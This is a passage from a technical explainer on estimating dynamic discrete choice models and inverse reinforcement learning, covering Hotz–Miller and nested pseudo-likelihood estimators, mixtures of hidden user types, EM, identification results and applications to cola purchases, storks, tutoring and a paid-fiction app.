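Everything here except the weights is now known. Substituting Q into the softmax rule gives an ordinary logit, a standard regression for choices between options. Any statistics package that allows a term with a fixed coefficient can fit it quickly. The log-likelihood of a logit has no local peaks below the global one, so the search can start anywhere.

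The replacement problem from the previous section is small enough to work through. As before, the operator replaces 10 per cent of new parts and 50 per cent of old ones, β is 0.9, and replacing is free. There are two weights, θ₁ for keeping a new part and θ₂ for keeping an old one. Step 2 gives these discounted totals:

| Starting with | Times the operator keeps a new part | Times the operator keeps an old part | Shocks |
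|---|---|---|---|
| A new part | 3.640 | 2.978 | 5.443 |
| An old part | 2.978 | 3.346 | 5.714 |

An operator who keeps a new part instead of replacing it gets θ₁ now and starts the next period in the second row instead of the first. The difference in Q is therefore 0.404·θ₁ + 0.331·θ₂ + 0.244, which must equal the log ratio of the choice probabilities, 2.197. For an old part, the difference is −0.596·θ₁ + 1.331·θ₂ + 0.244, which must equal 0. Solving the two equations gives θ₁ = 3.65 and θ₂ = 1.45, the same rewards as before. With more states than weights, the equations would not all hold exactly, and the logit would give the best-fitting weights.

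Sometimes the analyst can skip the linear systems altogether. Hotz and Miller point out that the calculation simplifies greatly when some action ends the problem, as sterilization does in their model. Exit does the same in the reading app. Its Q is 0 in every state, so V(s) = −log π(exit|s), and a state in which readers exit 81.1 per cent of the time is worth 0.21. The action values are then

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − β · E[log π(exit|s′)]

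An analyst can estimate what a reader expects from the rest of a long story using only the share of readers who quit at the next chapter. But any error in that share carries over directly into the estimate.

### How much do first-step errors matter?

Choice frequencies are unreliable in states with few observations. If 10,000 observations are spread evenly over 1,000 states, each state has ten, and an action that people take one time in twenty will be missing from about 60 per cent of the states. In Rust's data, few buses had gone more than 300,000 miles since their last replacement, so the estimated replacement rate at a given mileage in that range could be 0 or 1 depending on a single bus.

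Moderate errors of this kind have little effect on the discounted totals in step 2. This is easiest to see in the entropy version of the model, where the true choice probabilities maximize value. The slope is zero at a maximum, so slightly wrong probabilities give almost the same value as the right ones.

In the replacement problem, a new part is worth 1.609 more than an old one. If the analyst estimates the replacement rate for old parts at 55 per cent instead of the true 50, the discounted totals, calculated at the true weights, give a difference in value of 1.613. An estimate of 60 per cent gives 1.623, so doubling the error makes its effect about four times as large. The anchor calculation in the previous section is more sensitive to this error because it takes the difference directly from the logarithms of the replacement rates. With an estimate of 55 per cent, it gives 1.705.

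Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002), in *Swapping the Nested Fixed Point Algorithm*, turned this into an estimator called nested pseudo-likelihood. It starts with the three steps above. The analyst then uses the estimated weights to compute new choice probabilities, which replace the raw frequencies, and repeats steps 2 and 3. Rust's algorithm updates the choice probabilities many times for each change of weights. Nested pseudo-likelihood swaps these loops, finding the best weights for each update of the probabilities. Rawat and Rust note that if the process converges, it gives the same estimate as the nested fixed point algorithm when both maximize the likelihood of the choices.

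Aguirregabiria and Mira proved that every estimate in the sequence, including the first, has the same large-sample distribution as maximum likelihood, because the first-step noise drops out as the sample grows. Rawat and Rust describe the Hotz–Miller estimator as less precise than the nested one because of this noise. That is fair for small samples, and it can also be true of large ones if the analyst fits the weights by a criterion other than the likelihood, as Hotz and Miller originally did. With a likelihood in step 3, further rounds improve only the small-sample precision. In Aguirregabiria and Mira's simulations of the bus problem, the extra rounds also took more computing time.

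Kasahara and Shimotsu (2012), in *Sequential Estimation of Structural Models With a Fixed Point Constraint*, show that the process can fail to converge to a consistent estimate when updating the probabilities doesn't shrink small errors. For a single decision-maker, this is unlikely near the solution because the slope at the maximum is zero. It is a more serious concern in games, where each player's choices change the problem the others face.

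The other caution is that the zero slope protects against errors in the choice probabilities but not in the transition probabilities, which all the estimators described so far need. Transition probabilities are very hard to estimate when there are many continuous state variables. Kang argues that the choice-probability approach then merely replaces a computing problem with a statistical one, and that both get exponentially worse as the number of variables grows.

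### The same loop in inverse reinforcement learning

The standard procedure for maximum causal entropy IRL starts with trial weights. The analyst solves the soft Bellman equation for these weights and calculates how much of each feature someone with the resulting choice probabilities would accumulate on average. The analyst then compares these averages with those in the log. If readers would pay for five chapters on average under the model but paid for three in the log, the weight on paying is too high. The analyst adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap for its feature and repeats these steps until the averages match.

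This is nearly Rust's algorithm. When the reward is linear in features, the gap between the totals equals, up to chance variation in the logged transitions, the gradient of a log-likelihood that gives later choices less weight. Both procedures therefore maximize nearly the same function, and both have to solve the whole decision problem at every step.

The two methods differ in how they choose the next step. The outer loop in Rust's algorithm also estimates the likelihood's curvature and uses it to set the step size. In the simulations by Iskhakov and colleagues, it reached the maximum after about 13 likelihood evaluations. A procedure that follows only the slope, with steps of a fixed size, can easily take hundreds. Since the two models are equivalent, an IRL analyst can also use the better search method, or estimate the choice probabilities first.

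### Counting the operations

In a problem with 1,000 states, three actions and 12 features, one round of substitution takes about 3 million operations (3,000 state-action pairs times 1,000 next states). A Newton step takes roughly a billion, because the usual methods for solving n linear equations take on the order of n³ operations.

Newton's method is therefore not always the better choice. At β = 0.95, shrinking the error a thousandfold takes 135 rounds of substitution, or about 400 million operations, which is fewer than a single Newton step takes. At β = 0.9999, the same improvement takes about 200 billion operations.

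The table assumes a patient decision-maker and four Newton steps per solution, the number Iskhakov and colleagues needed for the bus problem. The numbers of evaluations and rounds are only illustrative.

| Method | Large linear systems to solve | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point, 50 evaluations | 200 | 200 billion |
| Maximum entropy IRL, 300 slope-following steps | 1,200 | 1.2 trillion |
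| Hotz–Miller | 13, once | 1 to 13 billion |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood, 5 rounds | 13 per round | 5 to 65 billion |

The last two rows give ranges because the amount of computation depends on how the program is written. The 13 systems differ only in their right-hand sides, so a programmer can do the slowest step once and reuse the result. Rawat and Rust note that a single system is enough if the analyst knows the reward of an anchor action. The logit adds little computation, since evaluating its likelihood with 100,000 observations takes a few million operations, however many states there are.

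These counts assume that any state can follow any other. In practice, a bus can move up only a step or two in a month, and a reader who finishes chapter 6 goes on to chapter 7. Solvers that exploit these limits can be far faster. Rust estimated that doing so would halve the time per solution even with only 90 states.

The computing time for a search is the time per evaluation of the likelihood multiplied by the number of evaluations. The time per evaluation depends on the number of states and, in a long log, on the number of observations. Hotz and Miller reduced it by moving the linear systems out of the search. Hidden types multiply it roughly by their number, as the 2007 survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models* points out. They also undermine the first step of the Hotz–Miller method, because frequencies in the log give only choice probabilities pooled across types.

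The number of evaluations depends on the search method and on how many weights are free to vary. Without formulas for the derivatives, an analyst must evaluate the likelihood at the current weights and again after changing each weight slightly in turn, so 12 weights require 13 evaluations per step. Equations that tie the weights together, such as Bunting and Ura's, leave fewer weights free, so each step requires fewer evaluations.

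## Hidden types: estimating a mixture of decision-makers

Choice-probability methods can be used for populations with hidden types, but all the ways economists have found to do this depend on following the same people over several choices. For years the methods seemed unusable for these populations because they start from choice frequencies that pool everyone together. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, quote John Geweke and Michael Keane's 2001 statement that Hotz and Miller's methods "cannot accommodate unobserved state variables".

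Unlike shocks and changing hidden states, a permanent type stays the same for the whole log, so it can lead a person to repeat choices. People can also repeat choices when nothing is hidden, because the last choice changes the reward of the next one, as when a reader who has paid for ten chapters stops noticing the price. Economists call this state dependence.

### Taste that looks like habit

Suppose that half of all households buy Coke nine times in ten and Pepsi otherwise, and the other half do the reverse. What a household bought last time has no effect on what it buys next. In the log, 41 per cent of pairs of consecutive purchases are Coke twice, 41 per cent are Pepsi twice, and 18 per cent are a switch. Households therefore buy Coke 82 per cent of the time after buying Coke, but only 18 per cent of the time after buying Pepsi.

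An analyst who assumes a single type can fit these pairs perfectly by assuming a strong habit, in which buying Coke once multiplies the odds of buying it next time by 21, but the forecasts are then badly wrong. If a shop gave every household a free Coke in place of one purchase, the habit model would predict that 82 per cent buy Coke the next time and 70 per cent the time after. In fact, half would buy it the next time, as always.

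Pairs of purchases cannot separate the two explanations, but a third purchase can:

| Last two purchases | Chance of Coke next, if habit | Chance of Coke next, if types |
|---|---|---|
| Coke, then Coke | 82% | 89% |
| Pepsi, then Coke | 82% | 50% |
| Coke, then Pepsi | 18% | 50% |
| Pepsi, then Pepsi | 18% | 11% |

Under the habit model, only the latest purchase matters. If users have hidden types instead, the older purchase is as informative as the newer one because both are evidence of the same taste.

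Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, measured how much this matters using data on cola purchases from 75,559 shopping trips by London households between 2015 and 2019. On 71 per cent of these trips, the household chose the same product as on the trip before. Their reward function includes a taste for each of seven products, a weight on price and a bonus for repeating the last choice, so it allows for both explanations of repeat purchases.

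With one type, the model implies that a permanent 1 per cent rise in the price of regular Pepsi lowers its share among low-income households by 0.59 per cent. With five types, the fall is 2.85 per cent. For regular Coca-Cola, the corresponding falls are 0.91 and 1.93 per cent. The single-type model wrongly treats loyalty as habit, and people with a strong habit hardly respond to prices.

The change also affects the estimated cost of a soda tax. With five types, a tax of 25 pence per litre on the two sugary products costs the average low-income household the equivalent of a one-time payment of £5.98, about ten times the single-type estimate. One type, which makes up a quarter of these households, bears about 95 per cent of the cost. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the estimated cost keeps changing as Chen and colleagues add types and its confidence intervals generally widen,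 but it stays well above the single-type estimate throughout.

### The mixture likelihood

Since the analyst doesn't know anyone's type, the likelihood of a person's record is an average over the types that person might be:

L_i = Σ μ_m · Π π_m(a_t|s_t), with the sum over types m and the product over periods t

Here μ_m is the share of type m in the population, and π_m(a|s) is the choice probability that follows from type m's reward. The analyst chooses the shares and reward weights that maximize the sum of log L_i over all users in the log. If transition probabilities are the same for every type, they can be left out of L_i because they multiply each type's term by the same number. IRL methods that fit several reward functions to one log often use likelihoods of this form too.

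The product has to be inside the sum because a person has the same type at every choice. In the cola example, the likelihood of three Cokes in a row is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5 per cent. An analyst who averaged over types separately at each purchase would get 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, and would lose the correlation between a person's purchases that makes it possible to infer their type.

Having several types makes the search harder. With one type, taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per choice, and for the logit in step 3 of the Hotz–Miller method, that sum has no local peaks below the global one. With several types, the logarithm applies to a sum, which it can't split into separate terms.

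Each of the resulting peaks has a harmless duplicate, because swapping the type labels of the payers and the waiters doesn't change the likelihood. But peaks that group readers differently can mislead. Suppose three groups of readers pay 5, 50 and 95 per cent of the time, and the analyst allows for only two types. The middle group can be combined with either of the others, and with 20 choices per reader, each grouping is a peak. Unless the groups are perfectly balanced, one peak will be higher, but a search that starts near the lower one will stop there.

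The usual remedy is to start from many points and keep the best result. Chen and colleagues used 150 random starting points for each number of types. With ten types, each run took just under five minutes, or about 12 hours in total. They also tried choosing the starting point by first fitting flexible choice probabilities for each type, without the economic model. That took around ten hours for ten types and did not produce a better result. However, their random starts were all small variations on one estimate, from a model with no types and no planning, so a wider spread might have found something better.

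### Sorting people and fitting rewards in turn

If the analyst knew everyone's type, estimation would be easy, because each type could have its own ordinary logit. And if the analyst knew each type's reward, it would be easy to work out who probably belongs to which type. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between these two problems. Arcidiacono and Miller (2011), in *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity*, combined it with the choice-probability approach. In the case of permanent types, the steps are:

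1. Guess the type shares, and the reward weights and choice probabilities of each type.
2. For each person, use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each type given the whole record. For type m, this is μ_m times the product of π_m(a_t|s_t) over the person's choices, divided by L_i.
3. Set each type's new share to the average of these probabilities over everyone in the log.
4. For each type, compute the discounted totals from its current choice probabilities and fit its weights with a logit, as in the Hotz–Miller method. Each person counts in proportion to the probability that they belong to the type, so someone who is 94 per cent likely to be a payer counts as 0.94 of a payer and 0.06 of a waiter.
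5. Update each type's choice probabilities, either from the fitted model or by counting choices in the log with the same fractional weights.
6. Go back to step 2, until the estimates stop changing.

Step 5 gets around the old objection that the log contains no choice frequencies for payers. The analyst can use everyone's choices, weighted by how likely each person is to be a payer.

The cola example can be worked by hand because each type has a single purchase rate instead of a reward. Suppose each household makes three purchases, and the analyst first guesses that the two types are equally common and buy Coke 60 and 40 per cent of the time. A household that bought three Cokes then has a 77 per cent chance of being the first type. Weighting each household by its chance of being the first type raises the estimate of that type's rate from 60 to 71 per cent. The next three rounds raise it to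 84, 89 and then 90 per cent, the true rate.

A guess of 50 per cent for both types would have failed, because every household would be equally likely to be either type and the weighted rates would stay at 50 per cent. Analysts who start from a single-type estimate add random noise to it to avoid this.

In the standard version of EM, no round can lower the likelihood. This guarantee no longer holds when the analyst updates the choice probabilities instead of solving the whole decision problem, because step 4 then maximizes a slightly different function in each round. Chen and colleagues prove that a similar algorithm converges when it starts close enough to the truth and satisfies a stability condition, but their result doesn't help an analyst find a good starting point.

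Step 4 requires solving a set of linear systems for every type in every round. The cola model has 546,875 states, which is far too many for exact methods. Chen and colleagues use a solver that improves an approximate solution step by step. They reduce computing time by stopping it after ten steps and continuing from the same place in the next round. For rewards that are linear in features, they prove that the number of steps doesn't affect the final estimate. The algorithm settles only when further solver steps leave the values unchanged, which is true only of the exact solution.

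The analyst must also choose the number of types. A common method is to use a score that rewards a better fit and penalizes extra parameters. Chen and colleagues instead chose five types because the price responses had roughly stopped changing by that number. Simulations tend to skip this step. Bunting and Ura, for instance, set the number of types in their EM estimator to two, the true number, which an analyst with a real log would not know.

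### Fixing the types in advance

Jeremy Fox, Kyoo il Kim, Stephen Ryan and Patrick Bajari proposed a method in 2011 that avoids the peaks. The analyst lays out a grid of candidate types, each with its own reward weights, and solves the decision problem once for each candidate. The analyst then only has to estimate the share of the population that belongs to each type. In their version, the analyst picks non-negative shares that add up to one, so that the share-weighted average of the predicted choice probabilities is as close as possible to the observed choices. This least-squares problem has no misleading local peaks, and neither does maximizing the mixture likelihood over the shares alone.

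In the cola example, a grid of purchase rates at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent gives the correct estimate, with half the population at 10 per cent, half at 90 and none in between. But if the grid runs only from 20 to 80 per cent, the best fit puts half the population at each end. Households would then seem to repeat their last choice 68 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 82 per cent.

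A wide, fine grid avoids this problem but is only practical when types differ in one or two ways. With ten values per weight, one weight gives ten decision problems to solve and six weights give a million. Analysts therefore usually let only a few weights vary between people and give everyone the same value for the rest. These shared weights aren't on the grid, so analysts have to search for their values and solve every candidate's problem again for each value they try.

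Bunting (2023), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, uses a grid to approximate a population in which tastes vary smoothly. The computation is the same as with a finite number of types, but the analyst chooses the number of grid points to approximate the population, without assuming that it contains that many kinds of people. This seems a more honest way to use types, since few analysts believe that consumers fall into exactly five kinds, for example.

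### How many choices per person are enough

Even a good algorithm can't identify the true mixture if several mixtures fit the log equally well. This happens in the cola example when the log has only two purchases per household. A population in which 40 per cent of households buy Coke 99 per cent of the time and 60 per cent buy it 17 per cent of the time would produce each pair of purchases as often as the true population. With a third purchase, the two populations can be distinguished, because 39 per cent of households in the alternative population would buy Coke three times in a row, compared with 36.5 per cent in the true one.

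Kasahara and Shimotsu start from a general version of this result by Peter Hall and Xiao-Hua Zhou. Suppose there are two types of user, each user makes T choices between two actions, the log records no features, and a user's choices are independent given their type. Each type's purchase rate can differ from period to period, so the unknowns are 2T rates and the share of users who belong to the first type. The log gives the frequency of each possible sequence of choices, and 2^T − 1 of these frequencies are independent. With two periods, there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies. With three periods, there are seven of each, and Hall and Zhou show that the equations then have a unique solution, apart from the labels of the types.

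Real logs also record features such as prices, and Kasahara and Shimotsu show how useful these are. Each sequence of prices gives its own set of equations for the same unknown types. If the features can take d values, there are on the order of d^T equations. In a simple case, three periods are enough for any number of types, provided that:

- the features take at least as many values as there are types;
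- the types respond to changes in the features in sufficiently different ways.

If a discount has the same effect on payers and waiters, watching them respond to it does little to separate them.

The simple case assumes that the last choice affects the next one only through the recorded features, and that any state can follow any other. A reading app violates the second assumption, because nobody goes from chapter 6 back to chapter 2. Kasahara and Shimotsu relax their assumptions in several ways, and show that six periods are enough when the last choice directly affects the next.

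If habits exist, consecutive choices are related even among people of the same type, but the extra periods let the analyst account for this. Among people of the same type who made the same first, third and fifth choices, the second, fourth and sixth are independent of one another, so they provide the three separate pieces of evidence that the simple case needed. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) extends the argument to people who make two decisions at once, such as whether to work and how much to spend. Identifying types in that setting takes more than six observations per person.

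These results assume an unlimited number of people. Three choices from each of a thousand readers may be far too few if the types are similar. Bunting points out that analysts have usually had to assume that types respond differently enough, because the data cannot confirm it.

Bunting's main result replaces this assumption with conditions on the model that an analyst can at least inspect. Each state in the log gives one average, the choice probability averaged over the whole distribution of tastes. If two distributions of tastes give the same averages in every state, no log can separate them. Bunting proves that this can't happen when the following hold, among some more technical requirements:

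- shocks are Gumbel, the discount factor is known, and one action is an anchor with reward zero;
- the reward is linear in the features, with type-specific weights on some of them;
- at least some features vary continuously and affect the reward;
- transitions are the same for every type and change smoothly with the current state.

The proof uses a result from neural network theory that weighted sums of simple curves can approximate almost any function. Here, each curve shows how the probability of choosing an action in some state depends on a person's tastes. If weighted sums of these curves can approximate any function of taste, the analyst can work out the population average of any such function, which determines the distribution of tastes.

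The result covers short panels and tastes that vary in several dimensions. It also implies that the data determine the number of types if it is finite. But the reading app's 600 states are discrete, so the condition on continuous features fails. A short log of discrete states and actions contains only a finite list of frequencies, which can't fully determine a smooth distribution.

### When the log starts partway through

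The mixture likelihood above uses the same shares μ_m for everyone. This is correct if people's records start before their types have influenced their states. Records often start later, so the first recorded state already reflects the type. Economists call this the initial-conditions problem.

In the first section's simulation, 40 per cent of readers are payers. In the state considered there, payers stay with the story 19 per cent of the time and waiters 12 per cent. If every chapter offered the same price and wait, about 2 per cent of readers would reach a third decision, and around 60 per cent of those would be payers. A reader who appears for the first time with a payment already on record is also very probably a payer.

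An analyst who ignores this will assume that such a reader is as likely as anyone else to be a payer. When the reader keeps paying, the analyst may attribute the later payments to the earlier one, which is on record, instead of to the taste that caused it. The analyst then mistakes taste for habit again, even though the model includes types.

The general solution is to let the shares depend on the first recorded state, so that μ_m becomes μ_m(s₁). Kasahara and Shimotsu's results let each type have its own distribution of first states, and Bunting's allow any relationship between type and first state. This requires more data because there are many more shares to estimate, so analysts usually assume that the shares vary smoothly with a few features of the state.

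Chen and colleagues make the stronger assumption in their theory that, by the time the log begins, people of each type have been making choices for so long that the distribution of their states has stopped changing. The analyst can then calculate that distribution from the type's choice probabilities, without extra parameters. The assumption is plausible for households that have been buying cola for years, but makes little sense for a 30-chapter story that readers start once and mostly abandon.

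Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, simplify their presentation by assuming that types are independent of all observed states. That can't be true in most such logs, because a user's type affects their choices, and past choices help determine later states. An app's owner can often avoid this problem by keeping each user's record from the first session onwards.

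### Leaving the distribution of types free

All the methods so far estimate how types are distributed. Someone who only wants to know whether habits exist might prefer to assume nothing about the distribution. Estimating a separate taste parameter for each person, known as a fixed effect, makes this possible, but with short records each taste estimate is very noisy, and this biases the weights that everyone shares. In a logit with two periods, the estimated effect of a feature such as price converges to twice its true size as the number of people in the log grows.

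Conditional-likelihood methods eliminate the taste parameters instead of estimating them. Suppose that household i's log odds of buying Coke are α_i, plus γ if its last purchase was Coke. The sequences Pepsi-Pepsi-Coke-Coke and Pepsi-Coke-Pepsi-Coke both start with Pepsi and then include two Coke purchases, so α_i affects the numerators of their probabilities equally. The softmax denominators are also the same, because in both sequences the household chooses twice after a Pepsi and once after a Coke. But only the first sequence has a Coke that follows a Coke, so the ratio of its probability to the second's is e^γ, whatever α_i is.

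If there are no habits, the two sequences should be equally common. In the habit model that fitted the pairs of purchases, the first would be 21 times as common as the second. The analyst can check this without knowing how many types there are or what they want. The comparison also avoids the initial-conditions problem, because the records being compared have the same first purchase.

Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, apply this approach to people who plan ahead. The cola comparison still works if the last purchase is the only thing a household carries into the future. The future value of buying Coke then depends on the household's taste but not on what it bought before, so that value becomes part of α_i and cancels with it. When the state accumulates, as a bus's mileage does, the future value depends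 on taste and state together. Cancelling it then requires more carefully matched sequences, and sometimes none exist for the weight of interest.

The method also discards a lot of data. In the cola example without habits, only about 3 per cent of households would have one of the two sequences above or its mirror image. Households that never switch contribute nothing. If prices vary, the analyst may also need sequences with matching prices. The cancellation also depends on the logit form of the shocks.

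For many purposes, the larger drawback is that the estimate leaves out people's tastes. The analyst learns how strong habits are but not how many people prefer Coke, and so can't forecast sales after a price change without further work. The estimate would also be of little use to an assistant that needs to know what a particular reader wants. It is most useful as a check on a mixture model, which should imply roughly the same γ.

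### Types that change

A budget or a mood may last for months and then change. Arcidiacono and Miller's method also allows the hidden part of the state to follow a Markov chain, moving between a few levels with fixed probabilities. Step 2 then has to compute how likely each level is in every period, and the analyst also has to estimate the probabilities of moving between levels. These probabilities also affect the value of each choice, because someone who expects a raise next month plans differently from someone who doesn't.

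Assumptions about how a hidden state changes are hard to check, and economists often choose them for convenience. Chen (2025), in *Robust Structural Estimation under Misspecified Latent-State Dynamics*, calculates how far an answer could move if such an assumption were wrong. Chen starts with a standard model in which today's hidden value is a fixed fraction of yesterday's plus noise. Among processes with the same long-run distribution and within a chosen distance of this model, Chen then finds those that give the highest and lowest answers consistent with the data and the economic model.

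In a model of demand for new cars, the estimated response to prices changes by at most 15 per cent in Germany and 6 per cent in France. The estimated benefit to consumers of an extra $3,000 subsidy for electric cars can change more, by about 25 per cent in Britain and France and by 103 per cent in Germany, where it still stays above $300 million in the worst case. For New York taxi drivers on weekdays, one measure of how working time responds to pay can change by 77 per cent.

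These are worst cases, so the actual errors could be much smaller. Chen also starts from a hidden state that changes gradually, so the figures don't measure the error from treating a changing state as a permanent type. An analyst with long records can look for that error more directly by estimating each person's type probabilities separately from each half of the record. If many readers are almost certainly payers in the first half and almost certainly waiters in the second, their types are not permanent.

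## Hidden types in inverse reinforcement learning, for human users and AI agents

Machine-learning researchers usually give each hidden type its own full vector of reward weights, whereas economists often let only a few weights vary. A full vector makes sense when types want different things, rather than just differing in how much they mind a price. In econirl's simulated example *Content consumption with latent viewer types*, two kinds of viewer use the same feed. Binge viewers keep watching the same category, while samplers quickly tire of a category, switch to another and leave sooner. A weight on repetition would need opposite signs for the two types, so scaling one type's reward up or down cannot produce the other's.

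The drawback is the number of unknowns. With 12 features and five types, the analyst has to estimate 60 weights and four population shares, compared with 12 weights for a single type.

### From one reward to several

In 2011, Christos Dimitrakakis and Constantin Rothkopf treated the rewards behind different demonstrations as draws from a common distribution, so one person's record is weak evidence about the next person's reward. In the same year, Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used expectation-maximization to sort unlabelled demonstrations into groups and fitted a reward to each group by maximum likelihood. Their method is similar to the mixture models economists were using at the time.

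In 2012, Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim removed the need to fix the number of types in advance. They used a Dirichlet process, a prior under which each new person either joins an existing group, with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one. If one group has 30 people and another has 20, the next person might have prior probabilities of 30/51 and 20/51 of joining those groups and 1/51 of starting a third. The person's choices then update these probabilities. The prior still favors some numbers of groups over others. With these settings, the expected number among 1,000 people is about seven before any data are observed.

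An analyst can also easily find types that don't exist. Halperin (2017) simulated consumer demand and found that noise in the behaviour of identical customers can easily look like real differences. For example, if every reader has a 50 per cent chance of paying at each choice and the log has ten choices per reader, about 17 per cent of readers will pay at most three times and another 17 per cent at least seven times. An analyst who sorted these identical readers by how often they paid would find light and heavy payers. A mixture likelihood offers some protection because it accounts for how much spread chance alone produces.

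### The same wants with more or less noise

Choi and Kim assumed that everyone chooses with the same amount of randomness. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) drops this assumption and lets people differ in both their rewards and their temperature, the σ of the softmax rule. The table shows why rewards and temperature are hard to separate, using four invented readers who consider only the immediate reward.

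| Reader | Rewards of paying, waiting and exiting | Temperature | Pays | Waits | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Keen but erratic | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Erratic | 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| Patient | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 24.5% | 66.5% | 9.0% |

No log can distinguish the steady reader from the keen but erratic one, because choices depend only on the ratio of reward to temperature. Zhu and colleagues therefore give every reward vector a length of 1, so that all differences in strength of preference count as differences in temperature. They also set the average reward over actions to zero in each state, in place of an anchor.

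Fixing the length is only a convention. Someone who hardly cares about the story and someone who cares a lot but taps carelessly may both end up with a high temperature. This doesn't matter for predicting their choices in the same environment, but it could mislead an assistant deciding whose wishes matter more when two users disagree.

The log can still show the direction of the reward, meaning the relative sizes of the weights. The erratic reader's log ratios are all half the steady reader's, whereas the patient reader ranks the actions differently. *TRAIL-IRL* therefore uses a crossed mixture, in which K reward directions and H temperatures combine into K × H types. With ten features, four directions and three temperatures, this takes 50 parameters, compared with 131 if each of the 12 types had its own unrestricted weights.

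Zhu and colleagues prove that long enough records determine the directions, temperatures and shares, and how many of each there are. The proof requires a known environment in which every state can be reached from every other. With S states, 2·K·H·S − 1 choices per person are enough, or 639 for two directions and two temperatures on an 80-state grid. The formula gives 4,799 choices per user for the 600-state reading app, but the proof doesn't apply there because users can't return to an earlier chapter. Shorter records may well be enough in practice, since the bound is sufficient but not necessary.

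They also prove that a mixture with a single temperature and the same number of types cannot reproduce a crossed mixture, but this result depends on fixing the length of every reward at 1. An ordinary mixture of the kind economists use sets σ to 1 and lets the weights have any length. It can reproduce the crossed mixture exactly if each type's weights are the reward direction divided by the temperature. The advantages of crossing are instead that it needs fewer parameters and shows which types share a direction.

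In simulations with 300 records of 500 moves each, the crossed model predicted new records better than the restricted single-temperature model. With two directions and two temperatures, the median gain in log-likelihood was only 0.0018 per move, but this makes an average 500-move record about 2.5 times as likely. With 1,000 moves per record, selecting models by a standard score that penalizes extra parameters gave the correct numbers of directions and temperatures in 90 to 100 per cent of runs. When records had only ten moves, adding more records improved the estimated rewards but hardly helped to classify individuals. An assistant that has to learn what one particular user wants therefore needs a longer record of that user more than it needs records from other users.

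Zhu and colleagues then applied the method to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks and found four reward directions and three temperatures. Younger birds more often belonged to a group that heads southwest, and older birds to one that stays in the north. Birds with high temperatures moved less directly but tended to be farther ahead on the route. Zhu and colleagues suggest that birds at the front may be searching for rising air, which the followers then use. If so, much of their apparent randomness has a purpose. A high temperature measures behavior that the reward features don't explain, so it isn't enough evidence of carelessness on its own.

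### Students who choose how to study

In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) studies students using tutoring software and clinicians treating patients. Apprenticeship learning means learning how to act from demonstrations, often by inferring a reward. "Offline" means the program learns only from existing records, without testing actions on students or patients.

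One of Islam's methods sorts demonstrations by their hidden rewards while learning a separate policy for each group. With 53 demonstrations from a probability tutor, it predicted students' decisions about how to work on problems better than the other apprenticeship methods and two deep reinforcement learning policies. Better predictions are good evidence that the students differ, but weaker evidence about what each group wants, since many rewards imply the same choices.

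Another method allows the reward to change within a single record by splitting the record into stretches of time and learning a policy for each kind of stretch. Across one educational and three clinical data sets, it outperformed all the apprenticeship methods that Islam compared it with. This is a reason not to treat types as permanent, since a student who is curious at the start of a session may just want to finish by the end.

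Islam also considers people who choose badly, which a softmax model handles poorly. Adding poor demonstrations without marking them as poor made the learned policies worse, but ranking demonstrations by quality made the extra data useful. The ranking adds information that isn't in the choices, but it also reflects a particular idea of success. For example, a student may skip the hard exercises because they are bad at learning or because they want a free afternoon, and we can't tell which from test scores.

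The dissertation ends with a classroom trial. Students made their own decisions, and the software intervened only when a decision differed from its learned policy. These students scored significantly higher on the final test than students whose tutor assigned activities without adapting to them. After adjusting for earlier scores, they also did better than students whose tutor used a reinforcement learning policy trained on a much larger set of records, and the software overruled them less than half as often. The policy in this trial came from the basic method, without the sorting into groups, so the trial supports learning from demonstrations in general but does not show how much hidden types add in a classroom.

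### Readers who pay and readers who wait

The fiction-platform study by Lee and colleagues is probably the closest meeting of the two fields. They estimate a separate reward for each hidden group of readers and use the text of the chapters as part of the state. Text makes it very hard to write down transition probabilities, because the analyst would need a model of what the next chapter will contain. They therefore use adversarial IRL, which can learn from the observed moves directly. For each type, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

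1. Simulate choices using the current reward.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish real moves from simulated ones. Real moves count in proportion to the probability that the reader belongs to this type.
3. Use the reward inside the classifier to compute new choice probabilities, and go back to step 1 until the classifier can no longer tell the moves apart.

The classifier's score for a move from state s to state s′ is

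f(s,a,s′) = g(s,a) + β · h(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward and h accounts for the value of future chapters. The original version of this method could separate the two only if rewards depended on the state alone and each action had a single possible outcome. A reward for paying depends on the action, so Lee and colleagues needed another way to identify h.

Once the simulated readers match the real ones, the exit anchor lets us read h(s) = −log π(exit|s) from the classifier's score for leaving, as in the Hotz–Miller method. The rewards of the other actions follow by subtraction. If readers have hidden types, each type needs its own exit probability, because a pooled exit rate would give payers and waiters the same value for continuing.

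In Lee and colleagues' simulations of other pricing policies, giving a reader some episodes free can lead that reader to buy more later. Rawat and Rust quote the explanation that free access helps readers with a high willingness to pay get through weaker episodes. The model therefore supports charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. A model without types could easily fail to capture this effect, because it would average these readers with others who never pay.

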